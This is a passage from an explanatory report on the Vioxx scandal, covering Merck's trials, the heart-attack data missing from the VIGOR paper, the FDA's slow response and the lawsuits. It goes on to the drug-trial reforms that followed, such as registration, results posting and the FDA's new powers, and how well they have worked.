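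The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. Merck's application covered 58 studies and 5,771 patients, but most studies were short, and only about 750 patients had taken the two lower doses for more than a year. The FDA's medical reviewer, Maria Villalba, noticed that in the six-week studies 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx had suffered a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 1 of 412 on a placebo. The rate on Vioxx was three times as high, but with so few events, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in four. Villalba wrote that only a larger set of data could settle the question. Singh told the senators that the FDA should have insisted on that data before approval, since patients could already choose from nearly 30 other painkillers.

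### VIGOR and the missing heart attacks

Merck was already running a trial large enough to help, but had designed it to study effects on the stomach. The Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research trial (VIGOR) began in January 1999 with 8,076 rheumatoid arthritis patients. Merck randomly assigned them to take either 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose approved for osteoarthritis, or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. The median patient stayed in the trial for nine months. Sandra Kweder of the FDA explained to the senators that Merck did not include a placebo group because patients without any pain relief would have suffered and left.

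Merck excluded people who took aspirin and people with recent heart trouble. It had a scientific reason to exclude aspirin users, because aspirin causes bleeding and would have made the drug's effect on the stomach harder to measure. But the exclusions also removed the patients most likely to have heart attacks, as Reicin had proposed two years earlier. Many such patients later took the drug. In one study of ordinary medical records, 42% of Vioxx users had a history of major cardiovascular disease.

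Despite the earlier discussions, VIGOR started without a set procedure for collecting heart events and deciding which ones to count. Its data safety monitoring board, the committee that watches a running trial's results to protect participants, had no cardiologist. Alan Silman, a rheumatologist on the board, said in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain* (2014) that the board probably had not had all the information it needed. Merck paid the members, and Silman had not joined another industry-funded board since.

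In the trial, patients on Vioxx had 2.1 serious stomach or upper-gut events per 100 patient-years (for example, 100 people taking the drug for one year), against 4.5 on naproxen. But they had more heart attacks, 0.74 per 100 patient-years against 0.15. FDA reviewers counted all serious events involving clots, such as heart attacks and strokes, and found them 2.37 times as frequent on Vioxx as on naproxen (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 4.06). Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told the senators that if 1,000 patients took Vioxx for a year instead of naproxen, about 24 fewer would have a stomach event, including eight fewer with a severe one, and six more would have a heart attack.

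VIGOR, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, made it hard for readers to see that patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen. It reported the stomach results as a reduction in risk with Vioxx, but reversed the comparison for heart attacks and reported a reduction with naproxen, to a relative risk of 0.2. It gave percentages without the number of patients. Berman argues that a careful editor should have caught this, and reports that the journal's editor later acknowledged that lax editing might have helped the authors make misleading claims. The journal sold 929,000 reprints of the article, mostly to Merck, for at least $697,000.

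The paper also left out three heart attacks, all in patients on Vioxx. The journal's editors reported this in December 2005 in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), after lawyers for patients had obtained a Merck memo from July 2000. The editors wrote that at least two of the paper's authors had known of the three cases more than four months before publication. Including the cases raises the number of heart attacks on Vioxx from 17 to 20, against four on naproxen, and the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00. The editors also found from a computer disk that someone had deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before the authors submitted it.

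Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date set in advance, according to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal. Thomas Schnitzer, one of VIGOR's investigators, told the trade magazine Pharm Exec that the monitoring board had chosen a specific date for heart data. Fixing a date stops researchers from ending the count at a convenient moment, but the count of heart events ended on 10 February 2000, about a month before the count of stomach events, so researchers had longer to record the drug's benefit than its harm. Singh told the senators that, as far as he knew, the paper never described its heart data as incomplete.

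The three missing cases weakened one of the paper's more reassuring conclusions. In the published figures, the excess of heart attacks seemed to fall mainly on patients whose medical history meant they should have been taking aspirin anyway. Among everyone else, nine patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, against four on naproxen. All three missing cases were in this lower-risk group, and adding them raised the Vioxx count to 12. The 95% confidence interval for that comparison, 0.91 to 12.78, still included no difference, so the corrected figures did not prove a danger to lower-risk patients, but doctors now had much less reason to think these patients were safe.

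### Merck's naproxen hypothesis

Merck's explanation for VIGOR was that naproxen had prevented heart attacks and Vioxx had not caused any. The idea was reasonable. Naproxen affects platelets somewhat as aspirin does, and without a placebo group nobody could tell from VIGOR alone which drug had moved the numbers. The hypothesis also made a prediction that anyone could check with arithmetic. If naproxen prevents a fraction *f* of heart attacks and Vioxx has no effect, then:

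relative risk on Vioxx = 1 / (1 − *f*)

In 1996 Merck's scientists had expected aspirin to prevent 25% to 30% of heart attacks. If naproxen also prevented 30%, patients on Vioxx should have had about 1.4 times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen. They had five times as many, a gap naproxen could fully explain only if it prevented 80%. The estimate of five was very uncertain, with a range of 1.68 to 20.13, but even at 1.68 naproxen would have had to prevent 40%. Observational studies, which follow patients in ordinary care, suggested that it prevented 15% to 20%. Naproxen could therefore have accounted for part of the gap, but it was very unlikely to account for all of it.

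Some evidence did support Merck. In the company's trials of Vioxx as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, patients on the drug had no more heart attacks than patients on a placebo after about 14 months. A 2001 analysis that pooled Merck's trials found no more heart events with Vioxx than with painkillers other than naproxen. Five of its seven authors worked for Merck. Psaty objected to such reviews because most of the early trials had been too small and too short to reveal much.

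Some of Merck's senior scientists also privately doubted the naproxen explanation. In March 2000 Edward Scolnick, the head of its research laboratories, wrote that the heart events were "clearly there" and resulted from the way the drug worked. Reicin looked for research showing that a painkiller like naproxen protected the heart and found only one study, of a different drug. In January 2001 Scolnick told Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, that it was impossible to prove that naproxen explained the whole difference. Merck nevertheless issued a press release confirming the "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" of Vioxx.

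A large trial of Vioxx against a placebo, with heart attacks as one of its main outcomes, would have settled the question. Arthritis patients could not go without pain relief for that long, but the Alzheimer's trials showed that people who did not need a painkiller could take part. Merck considered a dedicated heart study in 2000. Singh quoted a newspaper report of a slide prepared for senior executives, which said that there was "no compelling marketing need" for such a study and that announcing it would send an unfavourable message. Singh added that Merck had apparently announced a 30,000-patient trial in November 2001 and never started it.

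### What the FDA knew and what it could do

Merck sent VIGOR's results to the FDA in June 2000, and the agency's reviewers had the complete count of heart attacks despite Merck's omissions from the journal article. One reviewer, the cardiologist Shari Targum, wrote in February 2001 that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported Merck's hypothesis. She concluded that naproxen would be the preferred drug if only the effects on the heart were considered.

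That month the FDA put the same evidence before an advisory committee of outside experts. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist on the panel, said that heart attacks, strokes and deaths were clearly more common in the Vioxx group than in the naproxen group, but he thought that protection from naproxen explained at least part of the difference. David Wofsy, a rheumatologist, pointed out that the trial had not been designed to study the heart. The committee recommended that the label mention the heart risk but did not press for a trial to measure it. The FDA had disclosed or waived the interests of seven of the ten outside experts, in most cases without describing them. Berman emphasizes these interests, but the trial's lack of a placebo group was also a natural reason to hesitate.

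The FDA made its reviewers' data public for the meeting, so anyone who knew where to look could now see all 20 heart attacks. Nissen and two other cardiologists, Debabrata Mukherjee and Eric Topol, examined the data and published an analysis of VIGOR and three other trials in August 2001. They called a trial dedicated to heart risk mandatory. They also found that 0.74% of Vioxx patients had a heart attack each year, against 0.52% of people on a placebo in several older trials of heart-attack prevention. That comparison was weak because the two groups of patients were quite different. But Karha and Topol later noted in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (2004) that the warning had come from patients at low risk of heart disease. They wrote that the company called the evidence flawed and did not run the trial.

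Most doctors learned about Vioxx from journals, lectures and Merck's sales staff rather than from the FDA's files. Singh gave lectures that Merck sponsored. After VIGOR he asked the company for fuller data on blood pressure and heart failure. When it did not provide them, he added a slide of a man hiding under a blanket to his talks. A Merck vice-president telephoned his superiors at Stanford to complain. The calls stopped after a colleague of Singh's wrote to Gilmartin, and Singh told the senators that Merck had shared its data promptly ever since. In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter about its marketing and called the press release on heart safety "simply incomprehensible".

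The label did not change until April 2002, 22 months after Merck submitted VIGOR and 14 months after the advisory committee met. During that time the FDA and Merck were negotiating over the wording, because the agency could not impose a safety warning on a drug it had already approved. It also could not order the company to run a new safety trial. It could try to take the drug off the market, a drastic step on disputed evidence, or keep negotiating while patients went on taking it. Congress gave the agency stronger powers in 2007.

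The new label put the heart data under "Precautions" rather than the more prominent "Warnings", and said 50 mg was not recommended for long-term use. It included the reassuring heart-attack figures from the Alzheimer's trials but, according to Singh, left out that patients in those trials had died at almost twice the rate on Vioxx as on a placebo. Deaths from all causes are an imprecise measure of heart risk, especially among elderly people with dementia, but that difference is still a serious concern for a painkiller.

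Weak legal powers do not explain everything the FDA did. David Graham, a scientist in its Office of Drug Safety, spent three years studying the records of about 1.4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health-care provider. He found that patients on high doses of Vioxx had 3.7 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death faced by patients on Celebrex, a rival COX-2 drug. Patients on lower doses had 1.5 times the risk. In August 2004 he wanted to say publicly that nobody should take the high dose. He testified that managers had pressed him to change this conclusion and had threatened to stop him from presenting the work. Kweder said that colleagues had questioned Graham's methods and that he had revised the conclusion voluntarily.

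Graham's office had no power to act against a drug, so it had to persuade the division that had approved it, whose staff, he said, tended to defend their earlier decision. He also objected that the FDA's standard of proof protected patients before approval but protected the drug afterward. By his account, the agency asked companies for 95% confidence that a drug worked, then asked for the same confidence that an approved drug was harmful. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar reversal of the burden of proof in 1986. Graham said that one manager dismissed his study as "a scientific rumor" at a meeting on 22 September 2004, eight days before Merck withdrew Vioxx.

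### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Merck's decision followed from APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx), a trial of whether the drug could stop growths in the colon from returning, which would have given the company another use to sell. From February 2000, Merck assigned 1,287 people to 25 mg of Vioxx a day and 1,299 to a placebo, for a planned three years. The dose was half of VIGOR's, and because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain a difference between the groups.

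Serious clotting events struck 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo, or about 16 more for every 1,000 people who took the drug. For heart attacks and strokes alone, Psaty reported a relative risk of 2.25, with a range of 1.24 to 4.08. The data safety monitoring board recommended stopping the trial. Merck contacted the FDA on 27 September 2004, met its officials the next day and announced a worldwide withdrawal on 30 September. Sales of Vioxx were $2.5 billion the previous year.

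Singh called it a lucky break that a trial designed to win approval for a new use of the drug had exposed its danger. Kweder gave the FDA more credit, saying that after 2001 the agency had made sure Merck's long-term trials monitored heart events carefully, and that outside experts judged each case without knowing which pill the patient had taken. This was a clear improvement on VIGOR, and the monitoring board did its job. But the FDA was still relying on trials that Merck had chosen for other reasons to show whether the drug harmed the heart, while millions of people took it.

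The two groups in APPROVe began to differ visibly only after 18 months, which suggested that shorter use might be safe, but other evidence points to an earlier risk. In VIGOR, which used a higher dose, Karha and Topol saw the groups separate within 30 days. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) found a raised risk among British patients who had taken the drug continuously for three to six months.

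### When the danger became detectable

Merck's critics say that the company and the FDA could have recognised the risk years earlier. In 2009 Joseph Ross, Harlan Krumholz and their colleagues tested this by pooling published and unpublished trials of Vioxx against a placebo. Pooling can reveal a difference that small trials with one or two heart attacks each cannot show alone, and using only placebo trials avoided the dispute over naproxen. The group concluded that the danger could have been apparent in 2001, three years before the withdrawal, The Pharmaceutical Journal reported. Merck could have done the same analysis with its own data. Much of the data the group used was not public while Vioxx was on sale and came out only through lawsuits, which eventually produced some 20 million pages of documents, according to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*.

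Peter Jüni and colleagues put the date at 2000 in an earlier pooled analysis, published in 2004. Studies of ordinary medical records were less consistent. Of the five that Karha and Topol listed, four linked Vioxx to heart trouble, with relative risks between 1.4 and 3.15, and one found no link. Such studies can mislead because doctors may give a new drug to sicker patients, or to patients with more stomach trouble but healthier hearts. Merck called the studies flawed each time, and the FDA preferred to wait for trials.

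Moslemzadeh and colleagues asked how soon British health records alone could have revealed the danger. They identified 3,218 people who had taken Vioxx and then had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. In one analysis, they compared these patients with similar Vioxx users who had not fallen ill, and found a clear link after three years of sales. In another, they compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the illness with the same person's use in earlier months, and found a link after only two years. The second method is probably less reliable for a new drug, because sales were growing and people were more likely to be taking Vioxx in any later month, whether or not they fell ill. The researchers also knew in 2026 which drug and which illness to examine, which nobody searching the records in 2001 would have known for certain. Even so, both methods would have detected the danger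 before September 2004 without help from Merck.

### Merck's defence and the lawsuits

Merck has always denied wrongdoing. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, a letter on the company's behalf, Heinley (2006) called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false" and said that Vioxx had helped patients for whom no other medicine worked. Merck could also point out that it had given the FDA the full VIGOR data, had run the trial that revealed the risk, and had withdrawn a very profitable drug within days of the result, without an FDA order. British regulators investigated whether Merck had withheld data and found too little evidence to prosecute. Some specialists, including Silman and Krumholz, thought the withdrawal was a mistake. Krumholz would have kept Vioxx on sale and published all the data so that patients could weigh the risk themselves.

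An outside inquiry commissioned by Merck's board concluded that senior executives had not mishandled the drug's development, testing or marketing, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck's Vioxx Conduct Receives Passing Grade In Review By Outside Firm*. Merck had chosen and paid the investigators, so their report was not an independent check. Krumholz's view is stronger evidence because he had testified against Merck. After reading the company's internal e-mails, he said he had found nobody who meant to harm patients, only people who believed in their drug. Diane Vaughan had reached a similar conclusion about the managers who launched Challenger. Sincere belief does not excuse what Merck left out of the VIGOR paper, but it makes the case more useful as a precedent, because a rule aimed only at dishonest companies would not have caught most of what went wrong.

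Merck at first fought every claim separately. It lost the first trial, to the widow of a Texan man, but then won four of five federal cases and seven of 11 in state courts, according to Chemistry World. It was hard to prove that Vioxx had caused one particular person's heart attack, so these victories are little evidence about whether the drug caused heart attacks in general. In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the remaining US claims. In 2011 it agreed to pay the US government $950 million and plead guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx as a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, but the plea did not concern the missing heart attacks.

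By 2014, litigation over Vioxx had reportedly cost Merck nearly $6 billion, compared with about $11 billion in revenue from the drug. The cost came years after the sales and was smaller than the revenue, which weakens the argument that fear of a disaster keeps manufacturers careful.

### Estimates of the harm

Nobody can count the victims directly, so researchers multiply. They take the number of people who used Vioxx, the time they spent on it and their normal rate of heart attacks, and then apply the extra risk measured in a study:

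extra cases = people × years of use × normal yearly rate × (relative risk − 1)

Each term is uncertain, and the normal rate makes a large difference. With APPROVe's relative risk of 2.25, the drug would cause about six extra heart attacks or strokes a year among 1,000 people who would normally have five, and 25 extra among 1,000 people who would normally have 20. Published estimates vary accordingly, and *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, an article on unpublished drug research, gives far fewer deaths than Graham did.

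| Source | Basis | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Graham, in testimony to the Senate Finance Committee | Risks in the Kaiser patients | Nearly 28,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the US |
| Graham, in the same testimony | Risks in VIGOR and APPROVe | 88,000 to 139,000 in the US, of which 30% to 40% were probably fatal |
| *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* | Earlier published estimates | About 100,000 heart attacks in the US and about 10,000 deaths |
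| Moslemzadeh and colleagues | 16 extra events per 1,000 users, applied to 80 million users | Up to 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide |

The worldwide figure is the least reliable. It assumes that all 80 million users ran the same risk as APPROVe's volunteers, who took the drug every day for up to three years, but many people took it only briefly. Graham called his lowest estimate extremely conservative and preferred the range based on Merck's trials, which implies about 26,000 to 56,000 American deaths. The Kaiser figure is useful because it comes from ordinary patients, but it compares Vioxx with Celebrex, so it would be too low if Celebrex also carries some risk.

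None of these estimates subtracts the stomach bleeding that Vioxx prevented. But people usually recover from such bleeding, whereas about a quarter of heart attacks are fatal. Singh told the senators that patients could instead have taken an older painkiller with a drug that reduces stomach acid, a combination that was almost as safe for the stomach as Vioxx and carried no heart risk.

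## Drug-trial reforms after Vioxx and how well they have worked

The campaign to make drug trials more transparent began before Merck withdrew Vioxx. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit that accused it of suppressing evidence that its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) increased suicidal thoughts in children (Sim and Detmer 2005, *Beyond Trial Registration*). That September, about three weeks before the Vioxx withdrawal, an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. Vioxx later strengthened the case for making companies publish their results, and it was the main reason Congress gave the FDA new safety powers in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007.

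| Reform | Gap it addressed | Main scandal behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Journals refuse unregistered trials (2005) | A sponsor could bury a trial or change its main outcome unseen | Paxil |
| US duty to post results (2007) | Doctors saw only what sponsors chose to publish | Paxil and Vioxx |
| FDA power to order label changes and post-approval studies (2007) | The agency had to negotiate for both | Vioxx |
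| Enforceable risk-management plans (2007) | The FDA had few options between a label and a withdrawal | Vioxx |
| Sentinel, a system for searching health records (from 2008) | The FDA relied on sponsors' trials and scattered reports of harm | Vioxx |
| Europe's release of full trial reports (from 2010) | Outsiders saw summaries only | Diet pills and the flu drug Tamiflu |

### How registration exposes a changed outcome

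A trial's entry in a public registry lists its purpose, its design, who may take part and its main outcome, which is the measure used to judge whether the trial succeeded. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 largely to help seriously ill patients find experimental treatments. From 2005, the editors' journals required trials to be registered before the first patient joined, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* The editors could impose this without a law because companies wanted the journal articles, as Merck's purchase of VIGOR reprints had shown.

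Fixing the outcome matters because a trial measures many things, and some will look good by luck. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, and half of those flukes favour the drug. If a useless drug is tested on *k* unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one favourable fluke is:

1 − 0.975^*k*

The chance that a drug with no effect will appear to work on at least one outcome is 2.5% if the trial measures one outcome and about 50% if it measures 27 independent ones. Outcomes measured in the same patients tend to move together, so the real figure for 27 would be lower, but a company that chooses its main outcome after seeing the data still has many more chances to succeed than one that names it at the start.

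The original plan for Study 329, a trial of Paxil in teenagers, listed eight outcomes, and the researchers later added at least 19 more. In 2008, Jon Jureidini and colleagues, working from documents that emerged in lawsuits, found that the drug had failed on all eight planned outcomes and beaten the placebo on four of the added ones. The 2001 journal article nevertheless presented Paxil as effective. A registry entry would have let any reader compare the article with the plan.

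Sponsors can still edit an entry, but the registry keeps the old versions with their dates, so a switched outcome can be detected if someone compares them. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their registered or published plans and found misreported outcomes in 58. They wrote to the journals about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

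Registration alone would not have corrected the VIGOR paper. Merck reported the stomach outcome it had planned to report, but an earlier cut-off date for the heart data left some events out of the count.

### Large heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known evidence for registration is Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015). It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

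Supporters of registration would expect this drop. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so researchers might have reported success in almost half of them if they had been free to choose the outcome afterwards. About 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo, so tougher comparisons do not explain the drop.

A change in what the trials measured does not explain the fall in successes either, based on the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list. Sixteen of the 30 earlier trials and four of the 25 later ones measured something like blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can change more easily than it can prevent illness or death. Among the remaining trials, successes still fell from seven of 14 to one of 21.

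However, the study's before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of registration, because other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge both points and say that their study cannot show causation.

Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, so most of them probably began before ClinicalTrials.gov existed and were registered after they had started, though before publication. Late registration can still bind researchers who have not seen the results, but it is a weaker commitment than the theory assumes.

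The findings also don't transfer easily to companies. Most of the later trials had some company money or donated medicine, but the institute that ran or funded them had no drug to sell. It may also have favoured questions whose answers were in doubt, while companies back drugs they expect to work. Very large trials often fail in general. In a 2024 review, *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 such trials favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

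### What the FDA can now order

The 2007 law set deadlines for the kind of negotiation that had delayed the new Vioxx label. A company has 30 days to accept a safety change to its label or explain its objection. Talks normally last no more than another 30 days. The FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to comply, so the process should take about three months.

The agency can also require a risk-management plan for a drug, such as a pregnancy test before each prescription of a medicine that causes birth defects. It can order a study after approval if there are signs of a serious risk, so the company no longer decides alone whether to run one, as it did with a heart study of Vioxx.

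A safety study that the FDA orders may not be finished on time. In 2021 the agency approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, although some of its own experts had argued against approval, partly because the safety data were limited. It required the manufacturer to run a safety study of 300 patients. By the autumn of 2025 the study had enrolled 21, according to *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026). Liver damage was one of the risks the study was meant to measure, and the FDA had meanwhile identified dozens of cases that the drug possibly or probably caused. In April 2026 the agency proposed withdrawing the drug's approval.

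Hilzenrath found hundreds of such studies behind schedule. But for nearly nine in ten drugs with follow-up studies assigned at approval, companies had completed the studies and published most of the results, according to RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 article from a society of regulatory professionals. Both findings can be true, because a study can finish years late and still count as complete. Delays matter for patients, though, because Vioxx was on sale for only five years, and a study running years late might have finished after the drug was withdrawn.

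Sentinel reduces the FDA's dependence on the manufacturer by letting the agency look for harm without waiting for a sponsor to run a trial. Insurers and health systems keep their own patient records in a common format. FDA analysts write a query, each organisation runs it on its own computers, and the agency receives totals rather than individual files. Moslemzadeh and colleagues' British study suggests that such queries could have exposed the danger of Vioxx sooner.

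Analyses of health records can still give misleading results. When doctors reported many cases of bleeding among patients on a new blood thinner, Pradaxa, the FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare it with warfarin, the older drug. In 2012 it announced that bleeding did not seem to be more common on Pradaxa. David Graham, the scientist who had warned about Vioxx, was the lead author of a later FDA study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients. After adjusting for differences between patients on the two drugs, the study found less bleeding in the brain on Pradaxa but 28% more in the stomach and gut.

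### Missing results and the fines nobody has paid

The 2007 law also requires sponsors to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. They must list serious adverse events for each group of patients and, since 2017, deaths from any cause. Such reporting would have helped with Merck's Alzheimer's trials of Vioxx. Prescrire's *React against pharmaceutical companies' control over access to clinical trial data* (2009), an editorial in a French drug bulletin, describes how the published articles on those trials listed deaths without properly analysing them and called the drug "well tolerated".

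Posted trial results had already allowed outsiders to raise an alarm about a drug, though a better trial was needed to test whether the alarm was justified. After the Paxil settlement, GlaxoSmithKline put summaries of its trials online. In 2007 Steven Nissen, who had sat on the FDA's Vioxx panel, and Kathy Wolski used these summaries to pool 42 trials of the company's diabetes drug Avandia, many of them unpublished. They found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on the drug, with a confidence interval of 3% to 98%. The FDA restricted Avandia in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions three years later after experts re-examined a large company trial and found no clear excess risk.

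Many sponsors have not posted their trial results. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used the registry's data to check 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results for 40.9% of the trials within a year and for 63.8% overall (HealthDay, 2020). By September 2019, 1,523 trials still had no posted results, and compliance had not improved since July 2018 (Health Exec, *More than half of clinical studies fail to post results*). DeVito and colleagues blamed weak enforcement.

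In April 2026 the FDA said that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. This figure is hard to compare with the 36% missing in 2019, because the agency used a different method and did not disclose the period it had examined, as King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) points out. On 30 March the FDA had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, some of which were only awaiting a quality check.

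Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, Wicks and Clissold (2026), lawyers who represent the companies, think that missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible explain most lapses. Some evidence supports them, since sponsors with many trials, which can afford staff for this work, complied more often than small ones. But an innocent lapse leaves the same gap in the evidence as a deliberate one, so the sponsor's motive matters more for choosing a penalty than for judging the record.

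The FDA rarely imposes the penalties available for breaking trial-reporting rules. It can fine an offender up to $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026), but the agency's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of formal notices showed no fines as of July. Wicks and Clissold found that by April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. It sent further noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026). When campaigners petitioned for fines, the FDA refused and agreed only to publish its preliminary notices, Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reported.

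The FDA's restraint is odd because its notices seem to work. Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, called them very effective for the trials that received them. Califf had just led the agency and had an interest in defending its approach, but if the notices do work, that is an argument for sending many more. He and his colleagues also report that the law covers fewer than 15% of recently registered studies, because its exemptions include early-stage drug trials and studies that only observe patients.

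Since the registry is public, enforcement does not depend entirely on the FDA. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford, tracks overdue trials by sponsor. Publicity alone has a limited effect. When campaigners used the site's data to press 39 sponsors with poor records, compliance rose by an average of 2.17% in about three months, according to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026).

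### Full trial reports in Europe

A results table is still the sponsor's summary of the trial. The full report can run to thousands of pages and includes the plan, the statistical methods and accounts of individual patients who came to harm. In 2010, after researchers complained that they could not see the reports on two diet pills, the European Medicines Agency began releasing such documents on request. In 2016 it started publishing them for newly assessed drugs without waiting for a request, with personal and some commercial details removed.

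Tamiflu showed why the detail in trial reports mattered. Governments had stockpiled it partly because they hoped it would keep flu patients out of hospital. Researchers from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, spent years asking the drug's manufacturer, Roche, for the full reports. After obtaining them, the researchers concluded in 2014 that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours and found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions.

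The European Medicines Agency suspended most publication of clinical trial reports in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in 2023. The FDA tried publishing full reports in a small pilot and dropped the idea.

### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

The FDA needs staff to use its new powers, and many left in 2025. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026. Its leadership has also been unstable. Commissioner Makary resigned in May 2026, and his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, submitted a resignation effective 4 December, according to Bascom and Cooper (2026) in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*. Sara Brenner became the next acting head. Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that some analysts expect no permanent commissioner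 before President Trump's term ends.

In 2025, under Makary, the FDA began publishing the letters that explain why it has turned down a drug. Companies had often described these letters selectively to investors. A plan released in October 2026 still listed them among the agency's priorities for disclosure, according to *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026). A month later, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the agency appeared to have paused both publication of the letters and Makary's scheme of vouchers for unusually fast reviews. The FDA had started publishing the letters by choice, so it could stop without a change in the law.

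### The cost of delay

Every demand on a drug company can also delay a useful drug, and patients who die waiting are harder to count than patients a drug has harmed. The US government takes this objection seriously, and in the summer of 2026 it announced a plan to speed up American trials, which are losing ground to China (Bilodeau, 2026, *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*).

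The objection has little force against registration and results posting. Filling in a registry entry takes little work compared with running a trial, results are due after the trial ends, and a company seeking approval can ask for more time to post them. Post-approval studies can even get a drug to patients sooner, because the FDA may accept less evidence at first if more will follow. This arrangement fails when the later study stalls, as happened with Tavneos.

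Large safety trials are a harder case. After the Avandia dispute, the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs in 2008 to rule out a serious risk to the heart. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for relative risk had to be below 1.8 before approval, and eventually below 1.3. This reversed the burden of proof that Graham had complained about, because the company had to show that its drug was acceptably safe. The trials took years and enrolled thousands of patients. One found that saxagliptin sent more patients to hospital with heart failure. Another, of 7,020 patients with heart disease, found that empagliflozin cut deaths from heart disease and stroke by 38%, a benefit nobody had established before. By 2020 the FDA judged that the trials had found no general danger of heart attacks, and it proposed dropping the requirement. Meeting the requirement took time and money, but it also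 produced knowledge that companies had little reason to seek on their own.

### Companies still run their own trials

These reforms made the trial record easier to check and gave the regulator more power, but they left sponsors in charge of the trials. The sponsor still chooses the research question, the dose, the comparison drug and the patients, and it usually holds the data.

Those choices may matter. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Company-funded studies reported favourable results 27% more often (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) and favourable conclusions 34% more often. Yet they did about as well on the usual tests of sound method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who receives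 which treatment.

One explanation is that companies test more promising products. Another is that they design trials their products are likely to pass, and the usual quality checks would not detect this. VIGOR would have scored well on many of those checks despite Merck's choice of patients and comparison drug. Registration would have made those choices public but would not have prevented them.

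Prescrire argued that people independent of drug companies should run trials and analyse the results. Governments have not adopted that as a general rule, partly because someone else would have to pay. Independence from companies also does not guarantee openness. Trials sponsored by the US government were the most likely to break the reporting law, according to The Lancet's *Fewer than half of US clinical trials have complied with the law* (2020). Universities have also lagged behind industry. Only 46% of 1,091 trials linked to seven California universities and completed between 2014 and 2017 had results in a registry, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. Outside laboratories hired to do testing can also be unreliable. In June 2026 the FDA warned about some that had falsified drug data, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

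## Boeing's part in certifying the 737 MAX, 2009 to 2019

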